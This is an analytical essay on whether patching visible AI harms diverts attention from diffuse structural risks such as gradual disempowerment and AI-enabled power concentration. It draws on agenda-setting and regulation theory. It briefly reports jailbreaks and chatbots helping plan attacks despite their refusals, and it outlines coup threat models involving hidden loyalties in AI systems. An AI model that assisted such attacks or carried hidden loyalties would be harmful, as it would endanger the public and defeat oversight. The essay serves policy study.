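# How fixing salient AI harms can crowd out attention to diffuse structural risks

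## What the claim says and what its terms mean

In debates about AI policy, crowding out means that a partial fix leaves the remaining problem with less concern, agenda space, money or support for rules than it would otherwise have had. Agenda space is the limited number of issues that a legislature, regulator or news outlet can handle at once. The worry arises because AI companies can repair some harms quickly and others hardly at all. Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to carry out an attack. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, retest the request, and announce within a week that the model now refuses. Now suppose AI systems take over most paid work in a country, so that the government relies on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Its finances no longer depend much on whether its citizens are healthy and educated. Every AI system in that country may be working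 as its maker intended, and retraining them would not undo the change.

The chatbot's answer is a salient harm because it has an identifiable victim, date and product, which make it easy to report and to assign to someone. The change in the tax base is a diffuse structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power rather than from a single faulty product or event. Wei Dai (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* between problems that are legible, meaning obvious or understandable to company leaders and policymakers, and problems that are not. Critics of the industry argue that success with salient harms persuades people that markets and voluntary self-governance have AI under control, so diffuse risks get less attention.

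### What companies can repair

Refusals are the most familiar repair. Developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline, reward it for declining them, and often add separate software to screen its inputs and outputs. Outsiders can check the result by sending requests and counting the answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this with CNN in late 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, tested ten popular chatbots in 18 scenarios of planned violence, and found that eight of the ten would help. Companies also publicise successful refusals. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT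 Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026).

A bias fix starts with a comparison between groups. A developer might find that a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The developer then changes the training data, the model or the cut-off score, and measures again until the gap narrows. The choice of which gap to measure matters because closing one can leave another open.

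A jailbreak is a way of wording or setting up a request so that a model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. To patch one, developers collect prompts that worked and train the model, or a filter, to recognise them and similar ones. Other ways to jailbreak the model remain. *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes how the US government's watchdog reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite their safety refusals.

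All of these are partial fixes that leave some of the targeted harm in place. Further tests can reveal how much. The fixes also leave related problems that nobody was trying to solve, and the crowding-out claim is mostly about those.

### Structural risk

Discussions of AI risks that such repairs cannot address usually start from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and an accident is when a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so they direct policy at a single agent, either the malicious user or the careless engineer.

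Structural risk, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it, comes from the way a technology shapes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. By their test, different behaviour by one agent could have greatly reduced the danger from misuse or an accident, but would have left a structural risk roughly unchanged. Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914, whose interlocking schedules required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On a prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to cause the First World War and to widen it, although the trains ran as intended. A possible AI counterpart is software that tracks submarines and missiles so well that states fear losing the weapons they would need to answer a nuclear attack. Even a government with purely defensive aims might then escalate early in a crisis.

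Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Switching the brake back on would leave the competition and career pressure unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that safety in such cases also requires regulation and liability rules that bind every firm, though they accept that efforts by individual companies suit a problem like accidental algorithmic bias.

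Later classifications keep the idea under other names. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly and spread responsibility across many actors. They also warn that most real cases will mix several causes, as the Uber crash did. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. According to Grey and Segerie, the AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, but a slow loss of bargaining power would be hard to enter in it because it has no specific date.

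### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed account of a diffuse structural risk is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need may do more than elections to keep institutions serving people, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

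The economy depends heavily on people. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so workers' wages return to firms as demand for things people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into others, but AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. Firms without close human oversight would then outcompete firms that insist on it, and people would stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would speed up the replacement. As wages shrank, consumers would have less power to decide what the economy makes.

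States similarly depend on taxes and consent. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely more on oil or other rents than on their citizens' work and can be less responsive to them. A government that lives on AI profits would be in a comparable position. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order or stand aside in a revolt, and an automated security force would remove that check. In culture, ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with their communities. Once AI systems write, select and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms.

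Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions can worsen each other's problems just as well as correct them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which brings them friendlier rules and more profit. Well-meant remedies can also move a problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

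The drift can continue even if every AI system follows the goals its operators set, which is why Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. It can also seem beneficial for a long time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Gradual disempowerment* that the first firms and politicians to hand decisions to AI would succeed, which encourages rivals to follow. People might even grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence fell towards zero.

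The remedies that writers propose for structural risks therefore differ from patches. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, urges legislatures to pass the tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, which no company could do through a product update. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a harm that a developer could measure and reduce. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases where conversations with an assistant leave a user with a distorted picture of reality or lead the user to act against their own values. The paper distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a company could truthfully report less "disempowerment" in its chats while the structural kind kept growing.

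It is still unclear how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain, and the objections it lists include that advanced AI may help people solve the problem and that some futures run largely by AI might be good.

### Concentration of power

Concentration of power here means the use of AI to put economic, political or military control in few hands. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar considers the case where a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. They might seize an existing institution, grow rich enough to bypass institutions, or damage other people's ability to understand what is going on and organise against it. Automation makes each of these easier because it can replace the many willing people that large undertakings have so far needed. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. In *AI-Enabled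 Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) name the main dangers that could lead to a seizure of power: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

Extreme power concentration differs from gradual disempowerment in that somebody stays in charge. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, even executives and ministers may end up unable to change course. In the LessWrong post *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. That figure combines gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so making AI more obedient cannot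 remove the risk the post describes.

Concentration of power is less clearly "diffuse" than gradual disempowerment. A coup happens at a particular time and has identifiable perpetrators, and it would probably count as misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme. Companies can also take some measures against coups, and Hadshar considers audits for hidden loyalties and better internal security fairly tractable. The crowding-out claim applies best to the structural part of the risk, which is the slow accumulation of wealth and influence that might precede a coup.

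### The claim as a chain

Put as a sequence, the claim has four links:

1. A company repairs a visible harm.
2. People read the repair as proof that the present arrangement works.
3. Their concern about AI, or their demand for rules, falls.
4. The diffuse risk gets less attention than it would otherwise have had.

At the federal level in the United States, "the present arrangement" rests largely on promises. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the document as recommending internal controls, leaving audits to the companies' own boards, and providing for no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions. Someone who takes working refusals as evidence that companies can police themselves is drawing a conclusion about arrangements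 like this one.

Fixing a salient harm crowds out attention to other risks only if the fix reassures people and their relief spreads to problems it didn't address. The fix may not reassure anyone. For example, people who read that four chatbots refused requests but then helped anyway have little reason to trust refusals. There is also no crowding out if people feel relieved only about the problem that was fixed. If a hiring tool stops discriminating, people have good reason to worry less about that tool.

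A related argument is that officials neglect slow problems because crises keep them too busy, whereas under the crowding-out claim they neglect them because they feel reassured. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses "policy myopia" for the tendency to put visible crises before invisible structural risks. It argues that each crisis uses up emergency funds and analysts until institutions can no longer plan ahead. The support comes from a simulation in which human capacity to govern decays past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if institutions adopt standard countermeasures. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not based on observations of real legislatures.

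### Five outcomes and a missing comparison

"Attention" in the last link can mean several things, and evidence about one of them is often offered as evidence about another.

| Outcome | What it means | What crowding out would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | How much people worry about the diffuse risk | Fewer people call it serious |
| Agenda space | The place it gets in hearings, regulators' plans and news coverage | Officials and editors take it up less often |
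| Research money | Funds and staff for studying it | Funders and researchers choose other topics |
| Support for rules | Willingness to back binding measures against it | Fewer voters or legislators favour a law |
| Rules adopted | Laws and regulations in force | Legislatures pass fewer or weaker ones |

These can change independently. People can worry about a risk without wanting a law, and legislatures can fail to pass a law that most people want. The White House ceremony gave AI a prominent place on the political agenda but produced no binding rule. As for research effort, Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled concentration of power, although many study concentration of power in general.

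A low number of that kind does not establish crowding out, because the topic is new and hard to study, and the number might be just as low if no company had ever patched a chatbot. Crowding out means that a diffuse risk receives less attention after a repair (A₁) than it would have received at the same time if the company had left the harm unrepaired (A₀). Only one of these two situations happens, so researchers have to estimate attention in the other, for instance by telling some people about a repair and withholding the news from a comparable group.

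A repair crowds out attention to a structural risk if the risk gets less attention than it would have without the repair. Comparing attention before and after the repair can't establish this. Suppose a legislature holds two hearings a year on AI and the tax base. A chatbot scandal breaks, the company fixes the fault, and the legislature holds four hearings on the tax base the following year. Even though the number of hearings doubled, the repair crowded out three if an unrepaired scandal would have led to seven. If there would have been four anyway, it crowded out none.

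### The rival hypothesis

Visible harms may instead help draw attention to diffuse risks. On this view, a salient failure works as a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the policy agenda. People who had ignored AI start to notice it, and some go on to ask about jobs, elections and the power of the companies. The watchdog's report on attack planning led to new calls for congressional oversight, according to IBTimes UK. The White House commitment came at the end of two weeks of public alarm. During that time, Görgen recounts, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the securities regulator. The timing does not prove that the alarm caused the commitment. If it did, visible failure put AI on the agenda quickly, but the commitment the companies signed left them policing themselves.

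In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a more general, sociological argument for the rival view, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, while real ones argue, mobilise and sometimes reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the companies and states that gain from automation will use their influence against such resistance. Jedlička's reasoning also leaves room for crowding out. If people respond more to how they interpret AI than to its objective effects, a well-publicised repair may shape that interpretation and calm them.

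The two hypotheses can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. In the imaginary legislature, if there would have been two hearings again without the scandal, then the scandal raised the number to four, as the rival hypothesis predicts. The repair kept the number at four when it might have reached seven without the repair, as the crowding-out claim predicts. The hypotheses conflict directly over what happens to the extra attention a harm draws. A committee that meets about attack planning may go on to ask who controls the companies and how to fund the state when wages shrink, or it may ask only whether the chatbots now refuse such requests.

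## Theories of limited attention and of forestalled regulation

Since the 1970s, political scientists and sociologists have studied how public problems gain and lose attention. Economists have tried to explain why firms restrain themselves before any law requires it. Both lines of research grew out of older problems such as pollution and poverty, so applying them to efforts to fix AI harms takes some inference.

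### Why attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that Americans' attention to most domestic problems goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, conditions are bad, usually far worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups worry about them. A dramatic series of events then alarms the public and makes people confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, they realise that a real solution would be expensive and require sacrifices, because many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for instance, but drivers value their mobility. Interest then declines as people get discouraged, feel threatened by the subject or get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention. In the last stage,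 the problem gets little notice apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought Americans begin by assuming that technology can solve nearly every problem without real loss to anyone. That is true of some problems, but the most pressing ones usually involve one group exploiting another or withholding something from it, which better technology doesn't change. A quick patch after a chatbot scandal would seem to confirm the early optimism. People might then lose interest before asking which arrangements produced the scandal and who benefits from them. In that case, the patch would have crowded out those questions. But Downs also expected attention to fade without any repair, so the ordinary cycle of public attention could fully explain a drop in concern about AI in the months after a patch.

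Downs thought the problems that go through the cycle share three features. They hurt a minority much more than everyone else, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Gradual disempowerment has the last two features from the start, since many firms and customers gain from automation and a slow change in the tax base is dull. It lacks the first, because the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe would eventually reach almost everyone, though few people feel them now. A risk like that could stay in the pre-problem stage for a long time.

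A burst of attention can still have lasting effects. Downs's example is the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up during the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s. After the public had moved on, it kept running programmes, many of them successful, though with far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. Downs therefore held that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention on average than problems the public has yet to discover. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the cycle against the record of how the US government created and replaced its organisations. They found that this activity peaked either while public concern was highest or just afterwards. An AI company that patches a fault within a week is therefore acting at about the time when officials are most likely to set up something permanent. If the patch cuts the alarm short,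 it could prevent the creation of an agency that would later have looked at other AI problems too.

### Competition for a place on the agenda

Downs followed one problem at a time. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described many problems competing for scarce public attention in "public arenas", such as the news media. Each arena has limited agenda space, which they called its carrying capacity. A problem that does well in one arena can spread to others, but it needs a steady supply of drama to stay there, so its promoters keep redefining it. Once a company has repaired an AI harm, the problem loses much of its drama. Campaigners must then find a new angle or give up their place, which could go to a group worried about concentration of power, or to one worried about housing or crime.

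Communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu took this idea of competition further in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), which argued that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game in which one issue rises at the expense of others. News coverage and public attention are both limited. A network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and people who could name as many important issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average.

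Zhu tested the idea on the three problems Americans most often called the country's most important between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. For each of 48 weeks, Zhu counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news of three networks, and compared the counts with national polls. Deficit news drew concern away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again as the allies built up their forces. The recession did not fit the pattern, because news about the deficit or the war made people more worried about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters, who often speculated in those stories about the damage to the economy.

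The evidence for a strict zero-sum rule is therefore mixed. Zhu counts four of the six relationships between issues as competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. The opinion data came from 16 polls, with estimates filling the gaps between them, and the three issues made up only about 40% of the answers people gave. The recession was an exception to the rule, and it may be the more useful case here because a recession, like a diffuse risk, has no single culprit or date. It gained attention when reporters connected it to dramatic events. Coverage of a chatbot failure could likewise draw attention to concentration of power if journalists connected the two. The comparison is limited, though, because people feel a recession in their own finances.

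More news outlets do not necessarily allow more issues to get public attention. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, which applied Hilgartner and Bosk's model to blogs, concluded that blogs had added carrying capacity and given outsiders a better chance to be heard. However, only a few blogs counted as arenas in their own right, and bloggers competed for mainstream coverage like everyone else. Zhu had already suspected that extra news outlets would not increase the number of issues that audiences can keep in mind.

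If attention is zero-sum, fixing a visible AI harm frees attention that a diffuse risk could receive, which somewhat weakens the crowding-out claim. The fix can crowd out the diffuse risk only if the visible harm had been drawing attention to it, as the war and the deficit increased concern about the recession. Much then depends on whether officials and editors think of AI as one subject. An editor who always wants an AI story may replace a finished chatbot scandal with a piece on AI and wages, but one who ran the story only because it was a scandal will probably replace it with something unrelated to AI.

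### Long stability and sudden change

Governments often leave an area of policy alone for decades and then change it drastically, a pattern that neither Downs nor Zhu explains very well. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain it in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In many areas, they argued, a small circle of officials, firms and experts holds a "policy monopoly". Its members agree on what the problem is and keep outsiders away by presenting it as mostly solved, too dull or too technical. Change comes when opponents offer a different picture of the issue and take it to another committee, court or level of government. Once a few policymakers respond, others follow, and policy can change greatly in a short time. In American nuclear power, one of their main cases, a congressional committee friendly to the industry had long controlled the issue until critics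 took it to regulators, courts and the states.

A successful patch helps make the problem look mostly solved, which helps companies and the officials close to them keep control of AI policy. On this account, the patch contributes to the decline in attention, whereas in Downs's issue-attention cycle it only coincides with a decline that would have happened anyway. But policy monopolies of this kind sometimes collapse. A patch that fails publicly gives critics evidence that the problem isn't solved, and the resulting policy change may be larger than the one the patch delayed.

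Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which can set off such a change. Birkland defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause or could cause harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. This timing gives officials and industry little chance to agree privately on their own account of what happened. Many disasters are still soon forgotten, and Birkland found that focusing events help most when groups are already organised and have a proposal ready. Congress had argued over oil-spill law for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The Act required double hulls on tankers and made spillers liable for more of the damage, but it did not address how much oil Americans used.

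A slow loss of human influence produces no such event, but campaigners might use a related one to draw attention to it. Scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public interest until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988. Nobody could end the drought, but an AI company can fix its chatbot while reporters are still covering the story, which leaves campaigners less time to connect the story to a larger problem.

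These theories lead to different expectations in a simple case. Suppose a chatbot scandal prompts a legislature to hold hearings on AI, including a few on the tax base, and the chatbot's maker then patches the fault. On Downs's account, the hearings dwindle with or without the patch, so the patch takes little attention away from the tax base. If Zhu is right, the patch frees time that was spent on chatbots, and the tax base is one of many subjects that might fill it. Baumgartner and Jones give more reason for worry in the short run, because the patch helps insiders close the discussion, although another failure could reopen it on a larger scale. On Birkland's account, much depends on whether somebody has a tax proposal ready while the scandal is still news.

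Downs's and Zhu's theories are easier to reconcile than they seem. *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991) argues that cycles and competition belong in one explanation, since competition with other issues moves a problem from one stage of attention to the next. It leaves open which issues compete with each other, which is the question that matters for AI.

### How firms forestall a rule

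Attention does not become law by itself. Somebody has to campaign, and campaigning takes time and money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article in 2000, built a formal model of pollution policy around this cost. Firms first choose an amount of voluntary clean-up, Z₁. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, they and the firms lobby the government, which may require a further amount, Z₂. The firms then produce and sell their goods. Consumers stay out of politics if

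U(Z₁) ≥ U(Z₁ + Z₂) − m − f

Here U is the value to a consumer of a given amount of clean-up after any rise in prices, m is what that consumer would spend on lobbying, and f is the consumer's share of the cost of organising. Organising includes finding out how the pollution affects them and agreeing with others on what to demand. Because a campaign costs each consumer m + f, firms can clean up less than a campaign would make them and still leave consumers no worse off for not campaigning. The firms clean up just enough to reach that point.

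How much firms clean up voluntarily depends on f, the cost to consumers of organising. When f is very high, consumers would not campaign even against firms that had done nothing, so the firms do nothing. When f is somewhat lower, firms clean up just enough to prevent a campaign, and they have to do more as f falls. When f is very low, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting them, and voluntary action can stop.

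The argument applies fairly directly to AI. Parents can easily understand why a chatbot should not help a teenager plan an attack, and can easily find other parents who agree. They would find it much harder to work out how a shift from wage taxes to AI taxes might weaken citizens' influence over their government, or to agree on a remedy. A company that follows its interests will therefore fix the chatbot and do nothing about the tax base, and it doesn't need to deceive anyone to do so.

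Each firm would also prefer that its competitors take the voluntary action needed to keep regulation away, and Maxwell and colleagues show that firms can forestall rules in more cases if they coordinate. Joint pledges such as the White House commitment of September 2026 might help AI companies do this. In their economic model, though, firms cannot reverse their voluntary action, for example because they have built it into the production process. An AI company can drop a promise, and its next AI model may comply with requests that the last one refused. People who noticed this would have less reason to call off a campaign for regulation.

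Maxwell and colleagues' evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals whose release the US government did not regulate. A 1986 law required companies to report their releases, which made it much easier for the public to find out about them. Between 1987 and 1992, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40%. The Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary programme for the same chemicals in 1991, and from that year to 1994 their releases fell by 42%, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. States with more members of conservation groups per head also had lower releases for a given value of industrial shipments. These findings fit the idea that firms clean up when they feel threatened by regulation. They are much weaker evidence that the clean-up prevented any law, which is the half of the theory that the crowding-out claim depends on.

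Maxwell and colleagues prove that, in their model, consumers end up better off when firms forestall a rule by cleaning up voluntarily than if the firms had done nothing and the consumers had fought for the rule. The proof assumes that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. Voluntary clean-up then improves what consumers could get from a campaign, because they start with less pollution and need to lobby less. If they still choose not to campaign, they must be at least as well off as they would be if they did.

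The result has limits, some of which Maxwell and colleagues point out. Lobbying tends to produce less clean-up than would be best for society, because each consumer hopes others will lobby, and voluntary action may widen the gap. They also mention a report that Union Carbide had used Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme, as a reason to refuse stricter practices. The limits that matter more for AI are that consumers in the model know what pollution does to them and face only one kind of harm.

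Voluntary agreements can also result from the failure of regulation rather than cause it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) presents a model in which governments turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. Someone who later saw the agreement and no tax might wrongly conclude that the agreement had forestalled the tax. The same mistake is easy to make about AI companies' promises in a country where the legislature would not have passed a binding law anyway.

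*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a dynamic model in which a firm can regulate itself, activists can organise a boycott, and a regulator can impose a rule. If no regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, so activists gain from being able to boycott and the firm loses. When a regulator is active, the firm instead restrains itself to head off public regulation, and the option to boycott harms the activists and benefits the firm.

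In Egorov and Harstad's game, the possibility of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also causes delay. A regulator who hopes to avoid the expense of making a rule has a reason to wait to see whether the firm acts, and the harm continues in the meantime. For AI, this suggests that the same repair could be a clear gain in a country with no regulator ready to act and a loss where officials were about to write a rule.

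### Voluntary action as a signal

Voluntary action can also make regulation more likely. Governments often hesitate to impose a rule because they do not know what it would cost, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate the cost. Vincenzo Denicolò showed in *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (2008) how a firm might resolve this uncertainty by doing more than the law requires. This is worthwhile for the firm only if compliance is cheap enough, so a government that sees it can infer that costs are low and tighten the standard. The firm may want a tighter standard because it hurts competitors that find compliance harder.

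The two arguments start from the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions. Innes and Sam (2008) include both motives among the possible reasons firms voluntarily cut pollution. Firms may want to discourage environmental groups from lobbying, or to bring about tighter standards that raise their rivals' costs. They may also want to avoid lawsuits, boycotts and inspections. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, adds that pollution may be a sign of wasteful production, in which case reducing it saves money. An AI company might likewise repair a chatbot simply because customers dislike the fault. Observers cannot infer the motive from the repair, and its effect on regulation may differ from what the company intended.

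When a company shows that its chatbot can refuse attack-planning requests at reasonable cost, a competitor will find it harder to tell a legislature that this is impossible. But that signal provides almost no information about the cost of taxing AI companies early or limiting how much power they accumulate, and those measures might well be expensive for the same company. Denicolò's argument is therefore a good reason to expect more rules against salient harms, but a much weaker reason to expect rules against diffuse risks, unless lawmakers who regulate chatbots also create a body with wider powers.

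### An illustration with two harms

This example uses made-up numbers to show how a repair might stop a rule that people would still benefit from. Suppose a proposed rule would remove two harms. Harm A is salient and costs people 6. Harm B is diffuse and costs them 4, but they think it costs only 1. A campaign for the rule costs 5 and always succeeds. People expect the rule to save them 6 + 1 = 7, which is more than the campaign costs, so they campaign.

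Now the company reduces harm A from 6 to 2. People think the rule would bring them only 2 + 1 = 3, so they give up the campaign. The rule would actually bring them 2 + 4 = 6, which is still more than the campaign costs.

The effect disappears if people see harm B at its true size of 4, because they then expect 2 + 4 = 6 from the rule after the repair and carry on.

| Situation | Harm A | Harm B as people see it | Perceived gain from the rule | Cost of campaign | True gain from the rule | What people do |
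|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 10 | Campaign |
| After the repair | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Stop |
| After the repair, with harm B seen correctly | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Campaign |

People who underrate harm B will think the repair left them better off. It gave them 4 without a campaign, and they expected a campaign to leave them with 7 − 5 = 2. A campaign would actually have left them with 10 − 5 = 5, so the repair made them worse off by 1. The reassuring result of Maxwell and colleagues can fail in this way. In their model, consumers accept a repair only when it is worth at least as much to them as a campaign, but people who misjudge one of the harms can accept less.

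The misjudgement also lets the company forestall a campaign with a smaller reduction in harm A. If people saw harm B correctly, the company would have to reduce harm A by 5, which is as much as they could have gained by fighting. If they put harm B at only 1, a reduction of 2 is enough. The difference of 3 is exactly the amount by which they underrate harm B.

This result depends on a single rule covering both harms. Nobody would pay 5 to campaign against harm B alone when they think it costs them 1, so harm B gets regulated only if the same rule also covers harm A. If the proposed rule had covered only harm A, the repair would still have ended the campaign, but harm B would have gone unregulated either way. Whether fixing visible AI harms forestalls regulation of diffuse risks therefore depends largely on whether the bills prompted by those harms are broad enough to cover both.

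The repair might also make campaigning easier. Suppose it convinces legislators that the rule is affordable, as in Denicolò's argument, and the effort a campaign requires falls from 5 to 2. People then continue campaigning even though they still underrate harm B, because their perceived gain of 3 exceeds the effort. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz have run experiments on whether people withdraw their support for a rule once a company has fixed part of the problem.

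## The argument as made in AI ethics and AI safety

Critics of AI have made versions of the crowding-out argument at least twice. The earlier version, published in 2018, came from AI ethics, a field concerned with discrimination, surveillance and accountability in systems already in use. A similar version came from AI safety, whose members mostly worry that far more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Wei Dai posted it on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, under the title *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, and asked readers for earlier statements of the idea. Commenters mentioned a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and some reasoning familiar among effective altruists. The person who selected the post for wider circulation called the argument simple and obvious but had never heard it before.

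### Bias research as a diversion

In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the technology law researcher Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum objected to the idea that engineers could solve bias and that doing so was the main task. Fairness was becoming a popular research topic at the time. Both thought bias was real, and Nissenbaum had helped start the study of it in a 1996 paper with Batya Friedman.

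Powles and Nissenbaum argued that engineers who treat bias as a fault in data or code lose sight of its causes in society. Fixing the bias can also do harm. If a facial recognition system makes more mistakes on women of colour, as audits of commercial systems had recently found, its developer can collect more images of their faces and retrain it. Police who buy the system can then track those women more reliably. Their most urgent complaint was that researchers, lawyers and journalists become so absorbed in making a system fair that they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

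A company may even welcome the discussion. Admitting that its product is biased is a fairly small concession, and the company can report each later improvement as a victory. Meanwhile, everyone who helps measure the improvement has accepted that the product will stay in use. A city council considering buying facial recognition might spend a year comparing error rates and never vote on whether the police should have it.

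Powles and Nissenbaum support this argument about agenda space by describing the debate around them, but they could not observe how the debate would have gone if nobody had worked on bias. Some people who first heard of facial recognition through its error rates may have gone on to question the technology itself. If so, bias research brought that larger question more attention than it would otherwise have had.

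Torkington (2018), in the technology column *Four short links*, saw little practical value in asking whether to build such systems. Torkington thought the world was very unlikely to coordinate to prevent a bad outcome, and gave climate change as evidence. That is a serious problem for risks that only a worldwide agreement could remove, but it matters much less for the decisions Powles and Nissenbaum had in mind, since a single city or hospital can decline to use a system. They wanted citizens to be able to hold companies accountable through outside bodies, and wanted it always to be possible to stop using a system that does serious harm to society.

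### From fairness to power

In *Don't ask if AI is good or fair*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri (2020) argued that the words "fair" and "good" can stretch to fit almost anything, so researchers should instead ask how AI shifts power. Most research gives accurate information to decision-makers such as police forces, employers and advertisers. Very little of it helps the people they make decisions about to investigate a system, contest it or get rid of it. Greater accuracy makes facial recognition more harmful when an oppressive police force uses it.

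Suppose the maker of a hiring tool closes the gap between men and women, and most employers in a region then buy it. An applicant whom the tool scores badly will be turned away nearly everywhere, with nobody to appeal to. The product would pass a fairness audit, but asking Kalluri's question would reveal that applicants depend on one supplier. Kalluri therefore wanted AI researchers to work with the communities that surveillance has hurt most, and to limit their ties with institutions that profit from monitoring people.

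Others in the field shared the worry about power but drew a different conclusion. VentureBeat's *AI ethics is all about power* quotes Fei-Fei Li, formerly chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, warning that badly managed AI would concentrate wealth and power in an elite few. Li had co-written a proposal asking the US government to invest $120 billion in education, research and entrepreneurship over ten years. Kalluri would have asked who would control whatever was built with that money.

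### Ethics washing

"Ethics washing" is critics' term for adopting ethical principles, boards or research programmes to look responsible and avoid binding rules. The legal and policy scholar Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies and governments were turning to ethics as a softer alternative to law. Wagner proposed several tests of whether an ethical commitment is serious, including independent oversight, participation by outsiders, and a clear statement of how the commitment relates to existing law and human rights.

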